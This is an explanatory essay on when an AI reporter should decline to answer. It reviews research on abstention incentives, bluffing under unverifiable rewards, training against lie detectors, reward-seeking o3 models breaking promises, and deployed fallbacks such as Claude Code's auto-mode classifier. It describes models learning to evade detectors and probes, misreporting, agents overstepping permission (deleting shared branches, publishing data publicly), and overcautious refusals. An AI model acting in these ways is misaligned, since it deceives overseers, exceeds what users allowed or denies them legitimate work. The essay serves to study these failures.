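Developers can also set a bar without meaning to. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, notes that an existing scheme with a penalty of 1 fixes the bar at 50 per cent confidence, however hard the questions are. GPT-4o also seems to have a bar, although nobody gave it one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), its refusals tracked its internal confidence, and it became more likely to answer than decline at about 77 per cent. A penalty of about 3.3 points per error would produce the same bar.

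Training that rewards only correct results should lower the confidence a reporter needs before it answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that such training selects against declining on every kind of question in the training set. It cites a benchmark in which models fine-tuned for reasoning were on average 24 per cent worse at abstaining. That average covers only two pairs of models, and the fine-tuning may have changed other things as well.

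A reporter that guesses won't always cause harm, because it may guess "no". But in the earlier example, only one of the 50 unanswered plans was harmful. A reporter that couldn't tell them apart, and whose training counted only right answers, would say "yes" to all 50, including the harmful one.

### Choosing the reporter that declines least

Selecting reporters by their test scores can have the same effect even if no reporter changes. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that know the same things, but one declines when it is unsure and the other guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on any test that counts only right answers. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

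OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini two percentage points ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, but deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order. The scoring rule can therefore change which model ranks first. The comparison doesn't show what made the newer model more cautious, because the two models differ in many ways. Gpt-5-thinking-mini was also wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer, so a model's readiness to decline doesn't make the answers it does give trustworthy.

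Better scoring has not yet removed the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, that the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models.

In the vault, selection could favour the human simulator. A planner that searches for good-looking videos will mostly propose plans that leave a human viewer in no doubt, and the simulator declines only when the viewer would be unsure. Suppose each training run has a 10 per cent chance of producing a human simulator, and that simulators decline less often than direct translators on the planner's proposals. A developer who trains ten reporters and keeps whichever declines least then has a 65 per cent chance of deploying a simulator, compared with 10 per cent for a developer who trains only one.

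Nobody appears to have tested this, and pressure to answer more often could instead make a reporter more honest. If smoke hides the diamond from the camera but the predictor has computed where it is, the direct translator answers and the simulator declines. Operators who select for coverage would do better to measure it in cases like this, where selection would favor the direct translator.

### When nobody can check a yes

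Many rewards can confirm only one of two possible answers. Tests, for example, can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used this asymmetry to find out when training teaches a model to bluff.

Their models read a short program and either called it correct or called it buggy and gave an input on which it fails. "Correct" always earned a reward *b*, with no check. "Buggy" earned *r* if the input really made the program fail, and nothing otherwise. Calling a buggy program "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns *b*. If a fraction *p* of the model's inputs make the program fail, the honest answer earns *pr* on average, so the bluff earns more whenever *pr* is less than *b*.

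One of the two code models found a working input 73.5 per cent of the time. If both answers earned 1, it would do better to bluff, and the honest answer would have to earn at least 1.36 to match bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest answer on at most 20 per cent of the relevant cases. No run collapsed when *pr* was greater than *b*. When *pr* was less than *b*, runs usually collapsed, unless the model got better at finding proofs before bluffing took over.

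Increasing the reward for the honest answer helped only up to a point. When *pr* was three times *b*, the two code models, which had been approving buggy programs, raised false alarms instead and recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct.

In one of the puzzle settings, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the model's activations before training. The probe could still recover the right answer after the model's honesty collapsed. Training had changed what the model reported but left the information in place, so the model was misreporting rather than just guessing. The models were small, and the researchers deliberately rewarded bluffing.

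A vault's operators might do so by accident. Suppose they are tired of false holds and ask the reporter to justify every "no", but not a "yes", with evidence they can check. The reporter will fail to justify some correct "no" answers because the evidence is too hard to find or explain. This would lower *p* without changing the reward for a "yes", and a reporter trained further this way would have an incentive to approve the screen plan.

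The order of training can reduce this effect. In one setting, Bottman and Oblomkov first gave a large reward for proofs, until the model had become good at finding them, and then cut the reward. Three runs trained this way stayed at least 67 per cent honest, while runs with the lower reward from the start were at most 47 per cent honest after 160 steps.

To encourage a reporter to pay attention to what is really happening, some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's prize contest proposed rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, which a human simulator ignores.

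ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person watching the video would think the diamond is 90 per cent likely to be safe. The reporter takes some digits from the state that are unrelated to the diamond, and answers yes for nine values out of ten and no for the tenth. Its answers vary with the state, and their overall mix matches what a person would expect, but the operators learn nothing about the diamond from them.

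A reward for variety also discourages declining to answer, since a reporter that always says "I don't know" gives the least varied answers possible. ARC found a similar weakness in proposals to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI. On questions where people are unsure, the reporter could answer in an arbitrary code that the second AI has learned to read.

### What better feedback can't guarantee

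Scoring answers correctly isn't always enough to make a reporter honest. Under the conditions of Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem, even perfect feedback in training can produce an evaluation simulator.

The theorem also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the reporter never has to decide, for example, whether a diamond pressed from powder is still the same diamond. This assumption doesn't make honesty harder to train, and a real reporter would also face such questions.

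The companion result, that predictable mistakes in the feedback make every fully capable model a simulator, is more relevant to pressure to answer. No model can predict when a rater will accidentally press the wrong key, but a model can predict the mistakes of a rater who believes every clean video.

To reward answers about more plans, developers have to grade them. The extra plans lie outside the easy set, where people may be fooled, and a good fake fools everyone in the same way. Feedback that used to be right would then contain mistakes the reporter could learn. Training would reward a simulator for reproducing those mistakes, whereas before it only risked producing one.

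Applying the theorem to the vault is an inference. The companion result assumes that the answer affects only the model's reward, but the reporter's answer also decides whether the plan runs. The result still suggests that the most dangerous way to raise coverage is to reward answers that nobody can grade.

### Training against a lie detector

Developers might use a detector to flag dishonest answers, and train the reporter until the detector stops flagging it. This could make the reporter honest or teach it to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that both happen and identified some of the conditions for each.

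Cundy and Gleave built a set of 65,000 examples in which an assistant has background information that someone may want to hide. In one, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. Each example has a truthful reply and a deceptive one. They used 5 per cent of the examples to train a lie detector, a simple probe on a language model's activations. They then labelled the rest, giving an undetected lie a score of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

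If the detector caught every lie with the same probability *q*, lying would earn 2 − 3*q* on average, and would beat the truth only if *q* were below a third. The models lied far more than that. With a training method that lets a model try out many replies and reinforces the ones that score best, most replies were deceptive whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of the lies in the data. The models had found lies that the detector missed. In two of the runs:

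| Share of lies the detector caught in the data | Share of the trained model's replies that were lies |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 57% | 93% |

Here, staff who adjust a threshold can affect honesty after all. The detector caught about 91 per cent of lies when the researchers let it flag 1 per cent of truthful replies, but only about 68 per cent when they let it flag 0.1 per cent. Cundy and Gleave note that false alarms are a costly nuisance, so developers have an economic reason to prefer the lower rate. Someone who sets a detector to flag fewer replies to save reviewers' time, and also uses its flags in training, could end up training models to be evasive instead of honest.

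At the looser setting, about 90 per cent of replies were undetected lies when the penalty for drifting away from the original, honest model was weak, but lying fell towards zero when the penalty was strong. The penalty mattered much less at the stricter setting. Models also lied less when they learned from fixed pairs of replies instead of experimenting with their own. With realistic detectors, they lied in fewer than 25 per cent of replies, although this kind of training usually gives weaker results on other tasks.

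The experiment is simpler than the vault because every lie contradicted something in the prompt, so the truth was never in doubt, and the largest model had only eight billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave don't know whether the approach would work for much more capable models. Their detectors improve as models grow, but a stronger training signal would also let a model learn the detector's gaps from fewer examples. For a reporter, the share of false answers a test catches can matter more than whether anyone uses the test in training.

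### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn to seek whatever its grader rewards. It would behave honestly as long as it believed that honesty scored well, so in training it would behave the same as an honest model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this tendency by changing what models believed about the grader.

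They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run with no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

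| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, where a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, and in choices with no moral content, such as which quotation marks to use in a program.

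This result comes from one training run of one family of models. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. In most conditions it also made the models more honest, perhaps by bringing promises to mind. Still, the growing gap between the two copies is hard to explain without some effect of the training.

The choice that Højmark and colleagues set up resembles a reporter's, although they didn't study refusals to answer. An honest model would have admitted that it couldn't finish, just as an honest reporter admits that it can't tell. If months of training teach a reporter that definite answers score well, it might give them even when it can't tell, including on plans where nobody ever rewarded a false answer. Training against the false answers that people find might then teach the reporter only which false answers get found.

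### Hiding behind "I don't know"

Rewarding refusals can also keep a model from finding right answers. One common training method samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a hard question. Six are wrong and score −1 each, and two are "I don't know" and score 0. The average is −0.75, so training reinforces declining. If the model later gives eight refusals, all of them score 0 and none is above average, so the model learns nothing more from that question and never tries the answer that would have been right.

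*KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap". Early in training, when the model still gets most questions wrong, most groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, and models often end up declining every question.

Less extreme cases show the trade-off in numbers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small model on medical multiple-choice questions with different scores for declining. Taking every answer that was neither right nor a refusal as wrong gives:

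| Score for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 39% | 58% | 3% | 40% |
| −0.25 | 39% | 40% | 21% | 49% |
| 0 | 13% | 14% | 73% | 48% |

Raising the score to −0.25 replaced wrong answers with refusals without losing any right ones. Raising it to 0 removed right and wrong answers at about the same rate, so the model was declining more often but was no better at choosing when to decline.

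Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar collapse when they trained a model on school mathematics problems. The model always received a fixed reward for saying "I don't know", but received a reward for an answer only if it was right. Before training, about 70 per cent of its answers were right. When the reward for declining was far enough above the average reward for answering, the model was answering at most 20 per cent of the problems by the end of training.

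That is a difficulty for the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues recommend. If a reporter is right 90 per cent of the time at the start of training, its answers score zero on average when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9. The vault needs a penalty of 99, which would lower the average to about −9. Training could then push the reporter into declining everything before it learned which of its answers were reliable. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

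None of these models was deliberately hiding anything. But a reporter with some reason to withhold an answer could do so more easily in a system that rewards refusals. If it has computed that the screen plan hides a theft, a correct "no" earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, a small difference compared with the 99 points it would lose for an error. A penalty large enough to stop guesses therefore leaves only a weak incentive to report bad news, and operators who reward refusals would weaken it further.

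*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats the reward for declining as the value of the fallback, which agrees with the rule for choosing between a plan and a fallback. It also adjusts that reward to control how often the model declines. In the vault, these two uses can conflict. If the fallback is worth 0 and the developers set the reward to 6 to get more refusals, or to −6 to get fewer, they are training the reporter as if the fallback were worth 6 or −6.

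### Taking the threshold out of the reporter

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence target, for example by telling the model that an error loses 9 points, so it should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent confident. One model can then be the best at every target. Without a stated target, a cautious model would win under some scoring rules and a bold one under others. An auditor can also ask the same questions at several targets and check that errors fall as the target rises.

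Current models don't follow instructions about penalties for wrong answers well. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models about penalties of different sizes. The confidence they stated hardly changed as the penalty grew, and it remained about as useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, but the models didn't use it to abstain when they should have.

A natural response is to have the reporter give a probability and let a separate program compare it with the limit and decide whether to run the plan. Operators can then tighten the limit when a better fallback becomes available, without retraining anything, and staff who loosen it leave a record.

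The reporter still needs an incentive to give accurate probabilities. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* recommends combining a reward for correct answers with a *Brier score*, which penalises the squared difference between the reporter's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if not). The average penalty is lowest when the reporter states the true probability.

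Unfortunately, the Brier score only weakly discourages exaggeration near the vault's threshold, where accuracy matters most. If a plan has a 96 per cent chance of being safe, a reporter that states 99 per cent raises its average penalty by only 0.03², or 0.0009. A bonus of 0.001 for every plan that clears the threshold would more than offset that increase. Separating the threshold from the reporter therefore helps only if the developers don't also reward the reporter for getting plans through.

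### Grading honesty separately

The reporter can receive that reward even if nobody wrote a bonus for approval into its score. If developers train the planner and the reporter together on whether tasks succeed, the reporter earns a share of the task's value each time its yes lets a good plan run.

OpenAI's 2025 work on "confessions" tries to avoid this in language models. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer, and rewarded the confession for honesty regardless of the answer's reward. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. The same paper describes related work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more willing to admit hidden objectives.

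*Split Personality Training* goes further by putting the honest persona in an add-on set of weights that is switched off while the model produces its main answer, so training the persona can't change how the model does its main task. Confession training updates the same weights that produce the main answer, so the two kinds of training could interfere.

For a reporter, this would mean scoring each answer only against what the plan would do, not whether the task got done. That would remove the hidden bonus, but a grader would still have to decide whether a confession is true, and a model that goes by its grader's judgement could learn to confess only what the grader can discover. The experiments on confessions concern a model's own behaviour, and the evidence for that is often in the transcript. There may be no comparable evidence for the long plan, with its forty thousand small adjustments.

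### Auditing with known answers

Operators can test for guessing by slipping in plans whose outcomes they already know. They can create harmful plans by designing a theft themselves, since they then know how the trick works. They also need harmless plans, because otherwise a reporter that always declines would pass.

The audit is most useful when run before and after a change meant to reduce no-answers. Suppose the old reporter declined 50 of 1,000 harmless audit plans and approved 5 of 1,000 harmful ones, and the new one declines only 20 of the harmless plans. If the new reporter still approves about 5 of the harmful plans, it has probably learned something, but if it approves 20, it is more likely guessing more often. The no-answer rate falls in both cases, so operators can't distinguish them by that rate alone.

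An audit can cover only tricks that somebody has thought of, and a planner may find others. It also measures how the reporter behaves when it may suspect a test. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and an auditor who saw only that figure would have thought well of the model. Højmark and colleagues warn that good scores on alignment tests can't distinguish a reliably honest model from one that tries to please its grader.

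Their method could be used for a harder audit. Developers could fine-tune two copies of a reporter, one on documents in which the grader rewards definite answers and one on documents in which it rewards accuracy, and give both the same harmful plans. If the first copy approves many more of them, the reporter's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The method has worked only on models much simpler to test than a reporter, and the researchers needed many attempts to get reliable results, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the reporter's honesty doesn't depend on the grader.

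Operators could also keep a probe from before the change and compare its readings with the new reporter's answers. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe could still detect the right answer after the model had stopped giving it. Many of the lies told by Cundy and Gleave's evasive models scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms. The researchers had used neither the probe nor the lower threshold in training those models. If developers use the results to correct the reporter, that training also rewards evading the probe, so they will need another probe that hasn't been used to train it.

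## How do deployed systems handle frequent fallbacks?

Several products already check what an AI system is about to do and fall back on something safer when the check fails. None of them contains a reporter, but their developers have had to decide what happens after a refusal and what to do when refusals become so frequent that people stop tolerating them. The best-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software.

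### A default that asked about everything

Claude Code used to ask for permission before every file edit and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced an alternative in March 2026, calls this default safe but notes that it stopped people from starting a large task and walking away. In effect, the system treated every such action as if a reporter had declined to answer, and always fell back to asking a person.

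Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading what they approve. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does.

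A controlled study gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own code and may have been less careful.

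Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5 per cent of the rules as allowing any command and another 43 per cent as nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

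The official default stayed as strict as before, but fewer and fewer actions went through it. An operator who looked only at that setting would not have noticed the decline.

### A quick check and a slower one

Auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, a second language model that decides whether an action may run. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026 and has since extended it to all plans for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. File reads and most edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because they change nothing or are easy to undo. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and network requests.

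Unlike a reporter, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. It has no predictor's computation to read, so it has to infer what a command will do from the command itself.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The same reasoning supported using a fresh copy of the model in the Mythos 5 case. The classifier did worse on a test of dangerous actions when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tools' outputs. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

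The check has two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a one-word verdict, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it passes the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the classifier looks at the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the effect on three sets of actions:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
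| Harmless actions blocked, in a sample of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help that goes beyond what the user allowed. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local ones.

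The second stage releases about 95 per cent of the harmless actions that the first stage stopped, along with about 11 per cent of the overeager ones. The sample has only 52 overeager actions, though, so if the classifier missed nine of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. A reporter's correct prediction of the consequences would not have shown what the user had agreed to.

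Even if a system blocks only 0.4 per cent of safe actions, most of its blocks may be false. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions would produce about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones. The first stage alone would produce about 9 correct blocks and 850 false ones, and users would soon learn to ignore the blocks.

The looser, two-stage check could therefore stop more harm in practice. It catches 83 per cent of overeager actions, while the first stage alone catches 93.4 per cent but produces more false blocks. If those extra false blocks led people to switch off the check in sessions that contain more than about 11 per cent of the overeager actions, the first stage alone would catch fewer in total. Under the old default, a quarter of sessions were already starting without prompts.

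These rates depend heavily on the kind of task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an early version of auto mode on tasks designed to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8 per cent of the harmless ones, according to BestHub's summary of the results, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Permission is unclear less often in ordinary work, but when it is, a careful person would stop and ask.

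### What follows a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial, usually with the name of the rule that applied, and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job, and the task continues. Anthropic considers this essential to making false blocks tolerable, because each one usually leads to just a single retry. If every false block ended the session, a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent would end more than half of all tasks with 200 checked steps, as calculated in an earlier section.

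When an agent's first action fails, the alternative it chooses can be worse. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. If an agent chooses its own fallback, the fallback therefore needs the same check as the original action.

Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit.

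If false blocks were independent, they would almost never trigger these limits. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, the chance that any three given actions are all falsely blocked is about one in 16 million, and reaching 20 false blocks would take an average of 5,000 checked actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, it may block every upload to the company's own storage server if that server isn't listed as trusted. An administrator can add the server to the list without making the classifier less strict about anything else.

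At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a denial. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. The figure alone can't establish either point, because it doesn't show how many of those denials were correct.

The three-block limit also restricts how often a misguided agent can try again. If each of three dangerous proposals had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, at least one would get through 43 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to treat similar proposals alike.

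Handing the decision back to the user helps only if the user pays more attention than before. In the tester study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and the testers had approved 800 of those 937. Users might look more closely at a prompt that follows three blocks because such prompts are rare, but Anthropic's figures don't separate them from ordinary ones. The testers also added little as a second check, catching six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through.

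Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. It found serious harm, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

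### When the classifier gives no verdict

Sometimes the classifier returns nothing usable, which is the closest thing in auto mode to a no-answer. Claude Code does not run an unreviewed action on its own authority in these cases, but Anthropic's guide to error messages shows that the next step depends on the cause:

| Cause | What Claude Code does | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded or can't be reached | Denies the action | Waiting, then trying again |
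| The conversation is too long to check | Shortens it if possible, and otherwise asks the user or denies the action | A shorter conversation |
| A separate safety filter refuses to process the conversation | Denies the action, and tells the agent that this isn't a judgement that the action is unsafe | The user's own approval, or a new conversation |

Earlier versions treated a refusal by the safety filter as an ordinary block, so the agent got the same message and the refusal counted towards the limits of three and 20. Anthropic has since separated the two. A blocked agent should look for a safer action, but when there is no verdict, the action it proposed may have been fine.

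The classifier can also give a definite block because it lacks information. For example, it blocks a command that would delete whatever a variable refers to if the conversation doesn't show what that is. The agent can then resubmit the command with the exact location written out, so that the classifier can judge what it would delete. This resembles asking the reporter a more specific question.

When Anthropic's servers do the checking, ten responses in a row without a verdict stop the agent until the user sends another message, or end the run if it is unattended. In March 2026, an unattended run also ended when it reached the limit on blocks, because there was nobody to ask. The current version instead refuses the blocked action and lets the agent continue.

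Treating missing verdicts more strictly makes some sense, because the classifier can still approve something else after repeated blocks, but the agent has no way to get anything approved after repeated missing verdicts. However, the change means that blocks no longer limit the number of tries when nobody is watching. The earlier calculations on repeated proposals suggest that such a limit is most useful when every acceptable way of doing the task is likely to fail the check.

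### Loosening and tightening the rules

Some of auto mode's default rules have become looser. In March 2026, they blocked the agent from sending code straight to a project's main branch, because that skips review by colleagues. Simon Willison quoted this rule when he wrote about the launch in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The current defaults generally let the agent send code straight to the main branch of the project the user is working on, though the classifier still checks the content.

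Anthropic has tightened other rules. It has added a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, including sending private code or secrets outside the organisation. It has also given the classifier more information, such as whether code is going to a public destination and whether a command would destroy unsaved work.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples before and after changes of this kind. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. The published result doesn't include the false-block rate, so it isn't clear whether the extra information improved the trade-off between misses and false blocks or the classifier just became stricter.

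According to Vaughan (2026), OpenAI released a version of its agent Codex on 9 July 2026 with stricter instructions for the automatic reviewer, which then blocked ordinary work such as routine scripts for replacing passwords and keys. OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July.

These were changes to rules and instructions. They are easier to reverse than the reward-driven changes in a model's honesty that the previous section described, and outsiders can see some of them.

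Willison doubts that any AI-based check can protect an agent from hostile instructions hidden in what it reads, because such checks don't always give the same result. He would rather run agents in a *sandbox*, which uses fixed rules to restrict the files and network connections they can reach. These rules don't depend on what an action means, so they always give an answer. Anthropic objects that people have to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that tasks requiring network access break its isolation. Claude Code lets users run a sandbox alongside its classifier to limit the damage when the classifier makes a mistake.

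### Clarify, verify or hand over

Auto mode mostly leaves the agent to work out what to do after a block. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose choosing the fallback according to what is missing. In their design, *informed abstention*, software outside the agent intercepts each tool call and looks for three kinds of gap:

- If required information is missing, the agent asks for it. A request to "give Sarah a bonus" doesn't specify which Sarah, how much or why.
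- If the agent can't confirm the current state of the system, it makes one limited check and hands over to a person if that fails.
- If the user hasn't approved a high-impact step, the agent prepares it, states exactly what it will change and asks for approval.

The system also records what was missing and how the agent resolved it, so people can later tell a justified pause from a crash. It checks whether the conditions for acting are in place, but doesn't predict what will happen if the agent acts, as a reporter would. A plan could therefore pass all three checks and still have a harmful effect that nobody thought of.

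Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a prototype with seven models on simulated personnel and server-management tasks. In 120 scenarios something was missing, and in 24 the user had supplied everything and given explicit approval. They compared agents with no policy on pausing, agents with written instructions to pause, and agents whose tool calls went through the external checks. For three of the models, the results were:

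| Model | Policy | Hazardous scenarios blocked | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| | Written instructions | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| | External checks | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| | Written instructions | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| | External checks | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| | Written instructions | 81.7% | 62.5% |
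| | External checks | 90.8% | 91.7% |

GPT-4o with written instructions completed one of 24 authorised tasks and kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more tasks with the instructions than without them, so operators can't predict how such instructions will affect a new model without testing it.

With the external checks, all seven models blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of the hazardous scenarios and completed 75 to 92 per cent of the authorised tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian suggest that the blocking rate stopped near 91 per cent partly because agents sometimes refused without calling a tool, which left the external software with nothing to intercept.

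The test supports keeping the execution rule outside the agent, but it includes only 24 authorised tasks, so a single task changes a model's completion rate by about four percentage points. The scores also don't measure how often people have to answer or how long each answer takes, which they would find most tiring. Even the best models failed to complete two of the authorised tasks, a far higher rate than auto mode's false blocks on ordinary work. Users who met that many obstacles every day might well start looking for a broad allow-rule.

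### Sending the request to a weaker model

A fallback that immediately gives people something useful should meet less resistance. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. An older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, and the user is told. Anthropic argues that this is much better for the user than a refusal.

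These classifiers screen for misuse by the user, whereas a reporter would answer questions about what the AI's own plan would do. But the classifiers' fallback is much like running a simpler plan when the reporter declines to answer.

More than 95 per cent of sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no rerouting. The company acknowledged that it had made the safeguards stricter than ideal to release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had already complained about needless refusals by Anthropic's earlier filters.

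Some users get the fallback far more often than the average. Somebody who writes business software may never see it, but Anthropic chose to reroute most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would get the weaker model most of the time. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluation, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 was answering the flagged requests, so users in that field got almost none of the new model's advantage. Similarly, a reporter with a low overall no-answer rate could still be of little use in some areas if it declines most questions there.

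Anthropic's main remedy was to find out more about who was asking. Selected cybersecurity organisations could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards, and the company planned a similar programme for biologists. Knowing who is asking can help because a security researcher and a criminal may send the same request. But vetting takes time, and people who don't qualify still get the fallback.

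The company also made later safeguards more selective. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does. A probe reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious on for a further check. What the probe reads is closer to what a reporter reads than in any other deployed check described here, but it checks for misuse and can't answer questions about a plan.

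### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came so close together that they created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for a reply.

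The car has no separate reporter, because the same software drives and decides when to ask for help. The fallback is to stay put until a trusted remote person gives approval. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that such cars are generally programmed to stop and ask for help when unsure. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure".

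*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with state regulators, gives the fullest public account of the effects. According to the Waymo figures it cites, 829 cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on in 96 per cent of these cases, so somebody may have had to move it manually in as many as 64.

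Much of the delay affected people who had nothing to do with the cars. A stalled car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle for 41. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a car before other crews could get through. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. SFMTA cautions that its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded.

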